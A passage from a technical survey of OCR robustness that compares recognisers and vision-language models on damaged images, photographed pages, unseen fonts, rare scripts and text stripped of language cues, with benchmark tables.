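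Singh reasonably argues that short crops cannot explain why Gemini did much better than GPT-5.5, since both are general models that read the same crops. The rise in EasyOCR's median from about 2% to 16.7% could still come from the language, the type, the cropping, the damage or a combination. The controlled part of the study suggests that mild blur and noise are not the main cause.

### Which kinds of damage matter most

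The Devanagari experiment used only three kinds of damage at one range of strengths. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared 18 kinds in a pilot test on six VLMs. The researchers set the strength of each kind so that all 18 changed the image by the same amount on a standard measure of visual difference. The models answered 100 questions about text in the images. Each figure is the share of accuracy on undamaged images that the models lost on average.

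| Damage | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Glass blur (as if through textured glass) | 45% |
| Elastic warping | 31% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Red, green and blue layers out of line | 23% |
| Slight rotation | 14% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Darkening | 6% |
| Lower contrast | 4% |
| Fog | 4% |

Images that differed equally from the originals therefore varied greatly in how hard they were to read, probably because darkening and fog leave the outlines of letters in place, while pixelation and glass blur merge neighbouring strokes. Cheng and colleagues left pixelation out of their main test because it made characters unrecognisable even at moderate strength, and a test that no recogniser can pass is little use for comparing them.

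The main test, called OCR-Robust, has 812 questions and applies five kinds of damage at three strengths each. It reports how much of its clean accuracy each system keeps across the 15 conditions:

average retention = mean of (damaged accuracy / clean accuracy), with each ratio capped at 1

worst-case retention = lowest damaged accuracy / clean accuracy

The overall index is the cube root of the product of clean accuracy, average retention and worst-case retention, so a high clean score cannot fully make up for a large drop in accuracy under one kind of damage.

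On questions about charts, tables and geometry diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest clean accuracy of the 18 systems, at 78.2%. Its worst-case retention was 0.624, so its accuracy fell to about 49% in its worst condition. Gemini-3-Flash had a lower clean accuracy of 71.5% but a worst-case retention of 0.860, so its accuracy never fell below about 62%.

Worst-case retention averaged 0.826 on documents, receipts, handwriting and similar images, and 0.676 on charts, tables and diagrams. Misaligned colour layers caused much of the additional loss in the second group. Several models lost over 40% of their accuracy on the chart set when the layers were five pixels apart. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reading charts and tables depends more on fine visual cues.

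Two of the 18 systems used the recogniser PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 to extract the text, then passed it to a language model without the image. GPT-5.1 answered 60.6% of the document questions correctly from clean images but only 52.9% from extracted text, and its worst-case retention fell from 0.882 to 0.753. A model given only the text has to rely on the recogniser's output and cannot go back to the image to reconsider an unclear word in light of the question. Only one recogniser was tested, so the lower scores may be due to PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 rather than the two-stage design.

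Different kinds of damage can also reinforce each other. At medium strength, pixelation and artificial snow together lowered GPT-5.1's score by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Pixelation and elastic warping together lowered it by less than the sum of their separate effects. These interactions matter for real photographs, which often combine several faults.

These scores measure correct answers rather than accurate transcription, so misreading a word that is irrelevant to the question doesn't lower them. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly without seeing any image, and damaging the image can have little effect on such answers. Worst-case retention, however, tends to overstate the harm from damage because it uses the lowest of 15 scores. It would usually be somewhat below 1 even if the damage had no effect.

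### Curved, tilted and photographed pages

Blur and noise change how dark the pixels are. Photographing a page also moves the letters, because the paper curls or the camera points at an angle. For *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed all 1,355 pages of an existing benchmark and captured each page in five ways. Each score is an average of the results for text, formulas and tables, on a scale from 0 to 100.

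| Recogniser | Scanned | Warped paper | Photographed from a screen | Uneven light | Tilted camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.7 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 73.4 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.6 | 66.5 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 61.3 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 92.1 | 86.0 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 77.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 93.4 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
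| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

PP-StructureV3 is a pipeline of separate programs that first find the regions of a page and then read them. *TeleOCR* (2026) explains that such systems are usually designed for text in upright rectangles. On a tilted or curved page, a rectangle drawn around one line also cuts into its neighbours, so the recogniser receives parts of several lines. Pipelines also often misidentify reflections as the borders of a text region. PP-StructureV3's text error (edit distance on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.094 on the scans to 0.557 on the tilted photographs, while Gemini-3 Pro's rose only from 0.071 to 0.080.

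Bending a page leaves most of its information intact, so flattening the image with software should undo much of the harm. *DocPTBench* (2025) tested this on photographed pages. DeepSeek-OCR's edit-distance score on English pages, where lower is better, fell from 54.4 to 22.1 after flattening, which recovered most of the loss. Nearly all the other models improved too, but they still did worse than on the original files. The flattened text was still blurrier than the original, and straightening cannot restore detail that the camera did not record.

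The layout stage cannot explain all of the loss. DeepSeek-OCR 2 reads the whole page in one pass, without a separate program to find the regions, yet it scored 28 points lower on the tilted photographs than on the scans. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 finds the regions first and scored only two points lower. Training seems to matter at least as much as design. Cui and colleagues credit PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's steadiness partly to training examples with varied lighting and distortion. On tilted pages, version 1.5 scored 14 points more than the original PaddleOCR-VL. Theory predicts such a gain from training when the damage is merely unfamiliar and the text is still legible, but the developers changed several things between versions and no experiment isolates the effect of the training data.

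Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) presented this benchmark in *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* alongside an improved version of their own model, PaddleOCR-VL, so an independent test is useful. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, which has 1,475 newly generated pages in three versions: clean, digitally damaged, and physically recaptured. The recaptured set includes phone photographs of prints, photocopies and screens, as well as compressed screenshots. The paper tests 58 models, including releases up to September 2026.

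PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 64.5 on the clean pages, below the average of about 69 for all models. *PaddleOCR VL 1.6*, the model's documentation, reports 96.33% on a version of the older benchmark. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, but a below-average rank on undamaged pages suggests that the model had trouble with new page designs and content. Its resistance to damage carried over to the new benchmark better than its accuracy did. It lost 10.2 points on the recaptured pages, slightly less than the average model.

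Losses differed between designs:

| Design | Models | Loss on digital damage | Loss on recaptured pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds regions first, then reads them | 13 | 5.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Specialised for documents, reads the page in one pass | 19 | 4.1 points | 13.0 points |
| General VLM | 26 | 1.8 points | 9.3 points |

The specialised models again lost more accuracy than the general ones, as DeepSeek-OCR and Unlimited-OCR did on Devanagari. This may be because developers train general VLMs on many kinds of photographs, but the benchmark cannot separate the effect of training from that of model size.

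Recapturing the pages lowered scores about 3.5 times as much as damaging them digitally, so tests that only simulate damage can make a recogniser look more reliable than it is. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because two reviewers who compared the versions of the pages most at risk found 83 recaptured pages whose text they could not reliably verify. Most of these were long pages squeezed into a single photograph. Excluding them raised scores on the recaptured set by an average of 2.3 points, or about a fifth of the total loss, and hardly changed the ranking. Cui and colleagues had retaken photographs like these, which is one reason their scores are higher.

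Many of the errors in PureDocBench look plausible on their own. In a compressed screenshot, one model changed a subscription price of $99–499 a month to $39–$99, although it had read the clean version correctly. MinerU2.5-Pro dropped the word "Hazelnut" from a photographed menu, and the remaining list of ingredients still made sense. Even on an undamaged shipping document, GLM-OCR changed a total of $426,370 to $420,370, though it correctly copied the same amount written out in words.

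### Is the best recogniser on clean images the most fragile?

Some researchers have suggested a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that the model that did best on clean images was the most vulnerable to image damage. In their test, a model views some text and identifies its font family, size, style or colour from four possible answers, so the results don't measure transcription.

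Zhou and colleagues damaged the images with noise, blur, compression and rotation and tested three models. Gemini-3-Flash scored 66.7% on clean images and lost 17.3 points under blur. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.1% on clean images and stayed between 46% and 53% in every condition. The researchers conclude that the stronger model relies on fine details that blur destroys, while the weaker one uses coarser features that survive.

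However, the weaker model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had few points to lose. Nearly every model recognises colour almost perfectly, and a model that always got the colour right and guessed the other three properties would score (100 + 25 + 25 + 25)/4, or about 44%. On clean images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored only seven points above this baseline, and it lost about five of them in its worst condition. Gemini-3-Flash scored 23 points above the baseline and lost 17. Both models therefore lost roughly 70 to 75% of their margin over the baseline.

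The scores are also noisy. GPT-5.2 scored 53.5% on undamaged images in this test and 59.9% in the main one, a difference as large as the range of Qwen3-VL-8B's scores across all conditions.

The larger experiments do not support a general trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness either. Of the six recognisers that read damaged Devanagari, Qwen3-VL-8B was the most accurate on clean text and among the steadiest. In OCR-Robust, the published scores for the 18 systems give a correlation of about +0.7 between clean accuracy and worst-case retention on documents, so more accurate systems tended to be more robust. On charts and tables, the correlation is close to zero. Cheng and colleagues conclude only that higher clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness.

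On PureDocBench, the ten models with the highest scores on clean pages lost an average of 11.0 points on recaptured pages, close to the 11.6-point average for all 58 models. TeleOCR scored highest on clean pages, at 87.2, but lost 18.1 points, one of the largest drops, even though its developers built it to handle deformed pages. Dolphin-v2, a below-average model, lost even more. Claude Opus 5, third on clean pages, lost 7.7 points, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, sixth on clean pages, lost only 4.2 and finished first on the recaptured set.

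## Experiments with fonts and scripts the recogniser has not learned

Experimenters measure the effect of an unfamiliar font by keeping the image clean and changing the letter shapes. They usually train a recogniser from scratch on computer-generated text, so they know which fonts it has learned.

### Six training fonts and the letter e

In *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018) trained a line recogniser on 32,180 sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities* and *Ivanhoe*. They rendered each sentence in six fonts: Arial, Comic, Garamond, Georgia, Courier Italic and Californian FB Italic. On sentences from *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* in the same fonts, the recogniser's character error rate (CER) was 0.02%, or about one error per 5,000 characters.

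They then tested it on 3,742 sentences from *Wuthering Heights* in three unseen fonts. They also ran the test with the characters of each sentence shuffled, which kept the letters but removed the words.

| Unseen font | CER, normal text | CER, shuffled text | WER, normal text | WER, shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times | 7.2% | 8.6% | 25.1% | 26.5% |
| Comic Bold | 2.4% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 8.9% |
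| Arial Narrow | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 6.8% |

Arial Narrow and Comic Bold are variants of fonts in the training set, but Times is not. The recogniser got a quarter of the words in Times wrong, even though Times is a conventional book font with serifs, like Garamond and Georgia.

Nearly all of the errors came from the letter e. In a further test on short strings of lower-case letters in Times, the recogniser misread between 70% and 73% of the e's, typically as c. When e made up 6% of the letters, the CER on strings of four or more letters was 4.6%. Misread e's accounted for about 4.4 points of that, and the other 25 letters together for only a few tenths of a point. About a tenth of all characters in ordinary English are e's, so misread e's alone could produce the whole 7.2%.

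The pattern is close to the one-sided confusion that theory predicts for an unseen font. Sabir and colleagues looked for a cause and found no credible one. The mistakes occurred at every font size and next to many different letters, which counts against the obvious explanation, the thin crossbar of the Times e.

The surrounding letters did not help with e either, and its error rate stayed at about 72% whatever the string length. The recogniser also tended to read l as capital I in Times, but that error fell from 20.6% in two-letter strings to 0.5% in five-letter strings. This may be because context can settle a near-tie, such as l against I, but has little effect on a confident misreading.

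Sabir and colleagues had not given the recogniser a language model, so any knowledge of spelling came from its training sentences. To measure that knowledge, they compared strings that were common in those sentences with strings such as "bcgpq", in which even the letter pairs were new. In Arial Narrow, the CER on five-letter strings was 0.4% for common strings and 5.0% for new ones. The clearest example is the letter j, which the recogniser never misread in common five-letter strings but misread 28.5% of the time in new ones. Strings longer than five letters brought no further gain.

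The low CER on Arial Narrow therefore overstates how well the recogniser identifies the letter shapes. It recognised some of them poorly and relied on familiar spelling to compensate. It is less certain how much of this weakness is due to the new font, because Sabir and colleagues give no results for shuffled text in the six training fonts.

They also chose the three test fonts partly because the errors were large enough to measure reliably. The results show that a recogniser that is almost perfect on some fonts can fail on a common one, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, which would take many more test fonts to estimate.

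### From 50 training fonts to 200

Zhang, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *Adaptive Text Recognition through Visual Matching*, tested recognisers on 251 unseen fonts. They sorted a large font collection by name into regular, bold, light, italic and other fonts. The "other" fonts formed the test set. They picked 50 training fonts at random from each remaining group and generated 1,000 lines of text per font. They then trained four conventional recognisers, first on the regular fonts alone and then with one group added at a time.

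| Recogniser | 50 fonts (regular) | 100 fonts (bold added) | 150 fonts (light added) | 200 fonts (italic added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek et al., CTC version | 17.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Baek et al., attention version | 16.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| Tesseract | 19.2% | 12.3% | 10.8% | 9.1% |
| Chowdhury and Vig | 16.2% | 12.6% | 11.5% | 10.5% |

These are character error rates on perfectly legible text. Training on more fonts helps, but the returns diminish. The second 50 fonts lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points, and the next 100 lowered it by only 1 to 3. With 200 training fonts, the recognisers still got about a quarter of the words wrong.

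The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the number of fonts, because each new group also brought a new style and another 50,000 training images. A recogniser trained on 200 regular fonts might have done worse than one trained on this mixture, and one trained on more lines in the original 50 fonts might also have improved a little. The four designs turn image strips into text in different ways but had similar scores, so the choice among them mattered less than the training fonts.

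### Matching letters against samples

Zhang and colleagues argue that conventional recognisers generalise poorly because they learn what each letter looks like in the training fonts. They trained their own recogniser to judge whether two shapes are alike. To read a page, it needs a picture of every letter of the alphabet, ideally in the page's font.

The program first places these sample glyphs side by side in one long image. A convolutional network then converts every two-pixel strip of this image and of the line of text into a list of numbers. Because the same network processes both images, an e in the samples and an e in the text should produce similar lists.

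Next the program compares every strip of the samples with every strip of the text. For a sample strip with numbers g and a text strip with numbers x, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (g · x) / (|g| × |x|)

A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and the lowest possible score is −1. The scores form a grid, with the alphabet along one side and the line of text along the other. Where the text contains an e, the rows for the sample e should show a bright square. It is a square because the letter has the same width in both images.

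The real grid is messier, because part of an m resembles an n and the stem of a d resembles an l. A second network therefore cleans up the grid, using the positions of the strips and the known width of each sample. The program then combines the scores over the width of each sample to give every letter a score at each position in the text. CTC turns these scores into characters.

Much of the program's accuracy depends on the cleaning stage. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the later stages and took the best match for each strip, the CER with 200 training fonts was 38.3%. The full program achieved 5.6%, against 9.1% for the best conventional recogniser.

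That comparison is a little unfair, because the program had been given samples of each test font and its rivals had not. In a second test, it had to use samples from its training fonts instead. It tested several as references and kept the one that gave the most clear-cut matches. The CER was 7.2%, so the design still had an advantage, though a smaller one.

The matching program can also learn from scripts it will never have to read. Zhang and colleagues added hand-drawn characters from 30 alphabets to the training data and assigned them to English letters at random. Each letter therefore had an unrelated shape in each alphabet, which would make the added data meaningless to a conventional recogniser. The matching program can use all of it because it only judges likeness. The CER on the 251 fonts fell to 3.5% with samples of the test font and 5.3% without.

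The recogniser could also read English text written in the characters of 20 other alphabets, given one set of samples for each. Its character error rate (CER) was 7.9%, or 1.8% with an English language model. An unfamiliar script alone therefore causes little difficulty if the recogniser has samples of the letters to compare against, at least when the text is clean and the language is known.

### The long s

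Until about 1800, English printers set most s's at the beginning or in the middle of a word as a long s (ſ), which looks like an f with part of its crossbar missing. Few modern fonts use this letterform. Zhang and colleagues trained recognisers only on generated images and tested them on Google1000, a collection of scans from 1,000 historical books. The models trained on modern fonts usually read the long s as f, which turns "present" into "prefent".

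Reading the long s as f is the same kind of mistake as reading the Times e as c. The shape is sharp and consistent, and the recogniser assigns it to the nearest letter it knows. The f is wrong whether the transcription keeps the long s or replaces it with an ordinary s, the two conventions for old books. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, which tests models on natural-history books, scores each model once under each convention.

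The matching program had samples of old glyphs taken from the collection. With a language model, it got 8.0% of the English words wrong, compared with 11.4% for the best conventional recogniser. Without one, it got 14.9% wrong, compared with 12.9% for the best conventional recogniser. So the samples alone gave no advantage in word accuracy on real scans. The pages are also faded and show print from the other side, so unfamiliar type is only part of the difficulty.

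Training on old type reduces the problem but does not fully remove it. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026), Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues fine-tuned two recognisers on about 195,000 lines of real and imitated eighteenth-century print. The character error rates were only 1.05% and 0.60%, but the long s was still a recurring source of confusion.

### When leaving out a font costs little

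An older experiment on Chinese and English text had more reassuring results for unseen fonts. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Chinese/English mixed Character Segmentation as Semantic Segmentation*, trained a network on 36 fonts to find where one character ends and the next begins. They then retrained it 36 times, leaving out a different font each time, and tested each retrained network on the omitted font.

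For 32 of the 36 fonts, leaving the font out lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the median loss was 0.4. A few fonts did slightly better when the network had not trained on them, which is presumably chance. The large losses were confined to a few unusual designs:

| Font | Accuracy when left out | Accuracy when included |
|---|---|---|
| STCAIYUN (hollow letters) | 51.9% | 94.7% |
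| STXINGKA (slanted English letters) | 72.2% | 91.6% |
| STLITI (slanted English letters) | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| STHUPO | 93.2% | 96.9% |

Training on the hollow font removes most of the errors, as theory predicts for errors caused by an unfamiliar font. Training on the slanted fonts also helps, but many errors remain that more examples cannot fix, because this network can only cut vertically and no vertical line separates two letters that lean over each other.

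The small losses may not be typical of OCR. The task is one reason, since a network can find the gap between two letters without being able to tell e from c. The 36 fonts also include close relatives. Four have "kai" in their names, after a common style of Chinese type, so when Zheng and colleagues left one out, the network still learned from the other three. This fits the good performance of Sabir and colleagues' recogniser on Arial Narrow, a relative of Arial. The average loss on unseen fonts can be small even when the worst losses are very large.

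### Have vision-language models solved the problem for Latin fonts?

The recognisers in these experiments learned from a few dozen or a few hundred fonts, whereas VLMs learn from vast numbers of images, which must contain far more fonts. *FontUse* (Xin, Endo and Kanamori, 2026) compared old and new systems on 100 images of heavily styled lettering, such as brush scripts and glossy 3D titles, from a font-design website.

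| System | Average CER |
|---|---|
| Tesseract | 71.88% |
| EasyOCR | 36.23% |
| PaddleOCR (version 3) | 12.44% |
| olmOCR-7B | 3.78% |
| Xin and colleagues' method, using GPT-4o-mini | 2.18% |

The two systems built on VLMs did far better than the rest, but some of the gap may have nothing to do with letter shapes. The images have colours, shadows and backgrounds, and a program that fails to find any text in an image gets an error rate of 100% on it. Many of the display words are ordinary, such as "Latte" or "Mountain", so a language prior can help to complete them. With only 100 images, chance may explain the difference between 3.78% and 2.18%, but it does not explain the difference between 3.78% and 71.88%.

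Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of results in *GlotOCR Bench*. For the Latin alphabet, they rendered 4,000 sentences in many languages, using fonts chosen at random from 1,907 families. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a CER of 0.9%, and most of the 14 models were between 1.5% and 3.5%. Some of the errors involved rare letters rather than strange fonts. For example, models often confuse the Icelandic þ with p.

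Tests that ask VLMs questions about rendered text have given conflicting results on whether the font matters. *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025) found no clear difference between font families, although its researchers had expected cursive fonts to be harder. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that rendering choices could change accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. A font that imitates handwriting did the most harm, with a statistically significant difference from the default font in 15 of 20 comparisons, against 11 of 20 for a monospaced font.

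But *Reading, Not Thinking* had two of the models transcribe the handwriting font and concluded that recognition errors alone could not explain those losses. A model may copy a sentence correctly and still answer a question about it less well than if the sentence had been given as typed text. Accuracy on questions, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to CER. Differences in how large the letters appear can also easily distort comparisons between fonts. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which used only Arial, accuracy was lowest at 9 points and improved up to 32 to 48 points.

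VLMs seem to read text largely without recognising its font. In tests on 26 fonts, Zhou and colleagues found that 15 models read text almost perfectly but were poor at identifying its style. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones, but fine-tuning an open model on a small set of generated examples helped a great deal. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training data omitted the subject. Ignoring the font is mostly an advantage for transcription. It differs greatly from the older idea of identifying a page's font in order to read its letters.

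VLMs can still fail to read letters that are put together in unusual ways. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up, recombined and overlaid English and Chinese characters while keeping them legible to people. Models that did well on ordinary text often produced unrelated or incoherent words when given the altered text.

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested six models on a font that carries two texts at once, one in the outlines of the letters and one in the shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, most of the models read the outlines with near-human accuracy but almost never recovered all of the shaded text. At 64 by 64 pixels, where the outlines are illegible, the models read the shaded text well. They could evidently recognise the shaded letters, so unfamiliar shapes cannot be the main cause of the failure at high resolution.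 The outlines seem to interfere with reading the shaded text.

Broad training has nearly solved the problem of reading published Latin fonts on clean images, at least in the best models. It is unclear whether these models have learned to read new fonts or whether few fonts are still new to them. Developers of commercial VLMs don't publish lists of the fonts in their training data, and many websites use fonts from Google Fonts, the source of the 1,907 families. Scripts that rarely appear online allow a better test, since even a very large training set contains little of them.

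### 158 scripts

*GlotOCR Bench* covers 158 scripts, which Kargaran and colleagues sorted into three tiers by how common they are on the web. Only Latin is in the top tier. The middle tier has nine scripts: Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Greek, Han (Chinese characters), Hangul (Korean), Hebrew, Japanese and Thai. The other 148, including Linear B, are "low-resource", though tens of millions of people use some of them, such as Khmer, Sinhala and the Ethiopic script.

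The test contains 16,375 sentences, or single words where a script has little digital text. A model passes a sentence if its output has a CER of 5% or less. The scoring is lenient because it ignores spaces and takes the best result from four versions of the output, including one with the characters in reverse order. The table shows the share of sentences passed by seven of the 14 models, with each script in a tier weighted equally.

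| Model | Latin | Nine mid-resource scripts | 148 low-resource scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3% | 82.7% | 7.7% |
| dots.mocr | 93.1% | 78.1% | 7.7% |
| dots.ocr | 91.8% | 78.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| GLM-OCR | 89.5% | 29.8% | 0.0% |

These results date from April 2026. Neither proprietary model was its developer's most capable, and stronger ones have appeared since, so current systems may do better than 7.7%.

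The 7.7% average also combines two very different groups of scripts. Gemini passed more than 60% of the sentences in 12 of the low-resource scripts, including 99% in Tamil, 98% in Gujarati and 97% in Armenian. It passed none in 130 of the 148. For 103 scripts, none of the 14 models wrote any answer that was mainly in the right script. Kargaran and colleagues describe this as a threshold that depends on whether a model has had enough exposure to a script.

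Differences between models support that explanation over the idea that some scripts are inherently hard to read. dots.ocr passed 69% of the sentences in Thaana, the script of the Maldives, and none in Odia, an Indian script. Gemini passed none in Thaana and 82% in Odia. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 passed 98% in Tamil and 81% in Tibetan, but none in Georgian, Armenian or Hebrew. Every model received the same images, so the information needed to read them was available.

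Recognising a script is much easier than reading it. GPT-4.1 answered in the correct script for every Khmer and every Ethiopic sentence, yet none of its transcriptions passed. Kargaran and colleagues also gave it a hint naming the language and script and listing the exact characters in the image. Of the 149 scripts tested, results improved for 21, worsened for three and did not change for 125. The average gain was 0.7 percentage points.

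Han characters were the main exception, with a gain of more than 20 points. GPT-4.1 had already learned many of them but tended to replace rare characters with common ones that looked similar, and the list ruled out many of these substitutes. A list is little help if the model hasn't learned what the listed characters look like. Zhang and colleagues' matching program compared the text with pictures of the letters, which may be why it worked on new alphabets when the hints to GPT-4.1 mostly failed.

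The benchmark has some weaknesses in its lowest tier. Sixty-eight scripts have fewer than 100 samples, and a few have only one or two. At least half of the low-resource scripts have only one available font, so the results may reflect that font as much as the script. The software also draws traditionally vertical scripts such as Mongolian horizontally, which makes them look unlike most real examples. These weaknesses probably don't explain failure on so many scripts at once.

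### The wrong script instead of no answer

Most models still produced text when given a script they could not read, such as Georgian, instead of leaving the output blank or reporting the failure. Averaged over models and scripts, 68.4% of outputs were in a wrong script and only 6.0% were empty. Another 13.1% were debris such as repeated digits or punctuation, and 12.5% were in the correct script, though not necessarily accurate.

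dots.ocr was the exception, with 42.1% of its outputs empty. olmOCR-2 never left an output empty and used the wrong script 81.7% of the time. Both do well on Latin text, so accuracy on familiar text gives no indication of what a model will do with an unfamiliar script. The averages count every script equally, however, and most of the 158 are rare. Someone who scans mainly English and Russian would see far fewer such failures.

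Models tended to replace an unfamiliar script with a better-known relative, writing Syriac as Arabic, Coptic as Greek, Grantha as Tamil and Tangut as Chinese characters. This is the same kind of mistake as reading the long s as f, but it affects a whole script. However, Ogham consists of strokes along a line and looks nothing like the Latin alphabet, and models still almost always wrote it as Latin, probably because Latin is so common in their training data.

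Models also output the wrong script when reading real pages in languages they have learned much better. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five VLMs with traditional recognisers on scans of Ancient Greek and Arabic editions. The VLMs sometimes wrote in another script, but the traditional recognisers did not. A recogniser that can output only Greek characters cannot make this mistake, even when it misreads the letters.

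### Damage to unfamiliar scripts

Kargaran and colleagues made a second version of each image to look like an old document. They added paper texture and patches of missing ink, warped and faded the text, lowered the resolution and compressed the file. They then compared the six best models on the clean and damaged versions.

On Latin text, GPT-4.1 lost 13.8% of its clean score, the smallest relative drop, and olmOCR-2 lost 19.7%. The models lost more percentage points on the mid-resource scripts, even though their clean scores were lower. On the low-resource scripts, their clean scores were so low that they could lose only a few points, but the relative loss was even greater.

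Damage and unfamiliarity can reinforce each other in the toy recogniser. In the new font whose e averages 0.6, it misreads only about 2% of the e's on a clean page. With noise that makes it misread 16% of the e's in a familiar font, it misreads 37% in the new one. A recogniser can therefore seem reliable on a new font or script until the scans get worse.

Unfamiliarity may not be the only cause of the larger losses in *GlotOCR Bench*. Arabic and Hebrew distinguish some letters by dots or small strokes, and some Chinese characters differ by a single short line, so the same blur or missing ink removes more of the detail a reader needs. Kargaran and colleagues checked that the damaged text was still legible in Latin, Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic. In the other scripts, some of the damaged text may have been unreadable even to people who know the script.

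## Experiments that remove the help of language

A recogniser can output "already" because it made out all seven letters, or because "already" was a likely word after "has". A low error rate on ordinary text doesn't show which happened. Experimenters separate reading from guessing by printing clean text that is unlikely as language. They replace words with absurd ones, shuffle letters, or print random strings. The altered text counts as the correct answer, so a recogniser that turns "ayreadl" into "already" has made a mistake. Sabir and colleagues' shuffled sentences were an early test of this kind.

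### Words missing from the training text

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition*, trained four recognisers of scene text (text in photographs of streets, shops and signs) on the same 7 million or so generated images and tested them on photographs of single words. All four did better on words from the training set than on other words, by 15 to 22 percentage points. Shi and colleagues' program had the largest gap, reading 91.1% of the familiar words correctly and 68.7% of the others. Wan and colleagues named the effect "vocabulary reliance", and the *Out-of-Vocabulary Challenge Report* (2022) credits them with first revealing it in scene text.

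Unusual words may appear in harder photographs. To check, Wan and colleagues generated three training sets: one containing only words from a list of 3,172, one containing random strings of letters, digits and punctuation so that a model could not learn vocabulary from it, and one mixing the two equally. They also compared three ways of producing the output. An attention decoder writes one character at a time based partly on its earlier output, much as a VLM does. A segmentation decoder labels each part of the image separately. The third method is CTC. The table gives the share of clear photographs read correctly, first for words on the list and then for other words.

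| Decoder | Trained on listed words | Trained on random strings | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 93.7% / 61.0% | 83.2% / 73.3% | 93.0% / 80.1% |
| CTC | 91.6% / 73.6% | 81.8% / 71.5% | 86.7% / 74.3% |
| Segmentation | 92.3% / 78.8% | 84.2% / 73.3% | 91.2% / 80.6% |

Even after training on random strings, every decoder did about 10 points worse on the unlisted words, so the photographs of those words must be harder to read. Subtracting that difference leaves the effect of vocabulary, which is about 23 points for the attention decoder, 8 for CTC and 3 for segmentation. The attention decoder, which uses its own earlier output, therefore depends most on familiar words.

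Adding random strings to the training set raised the attention decoder's accuracy on unlisted words from 61.0% to 80.1% and lowered its accuracy on listed words by less than one percentage point. Much of the reliance on vocabulary therefore comes from the training text, and changing that text can reduce it. But the word list was far narrower than normal training text, so the gaps in accuracy between listed and unlisted words are probably larger here than in recognisers in use.

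### A page of random strings

DeepSeek-OCR is an obvious candidate for this kind of test because it compresses a page to between 64 and 400 vectors, depending on the mode, and so relies heavily on its decoder. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rendered the text of 112 English pages as clean images and then altered the text in several ways. The table gives average precision, the share of the output that is correct, in three modes, from Tiny, which uses the fewest vectors, to Base, which uses the most.

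| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Key words replaced with absurd ones | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random strings | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The paper's breakdown by page length gives identical figures for shuffling 5% and 10% of words, which suggests a copying error, so the averages are more trustworthy.

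Substituting absurd words, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly", lowered the Tiny mode's score by 11 points and the Base mode's by less than one. As Bayes' rule predicts, the language prior had more influence where the image evidence was weaker. The individual errors also fit this explanation. DeepSeek-OCR read "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a shuffled "repeated", as "expected". With random strings, it had no real word to substitute, and its output tended towards something pronounceable, such as "u'qtippy" for "qUtjpy".

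Liang and colleagues also weakened the image evidence by fitting more and more of a story into one image. At 2,500 tokens, the Base mode made small changes, such as writing "Yingxiu Road" instead of "Xingfu Road". At 3,000, its output began with an invented sentence about the growth of the Internet. At 8,000, it described the text as a placeholder for an image, and from 8,500 it produced only fragments of web-page code.

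Other systems read the same natural pages and random strings:

| System | Natural text | Random strings | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% | 4.9 |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4% | 80.0% | 17.4 |
| GOT-OCR | 98.0% | 57.7% | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7% | 56.8% | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.1% | 46.9% | 51.2 |
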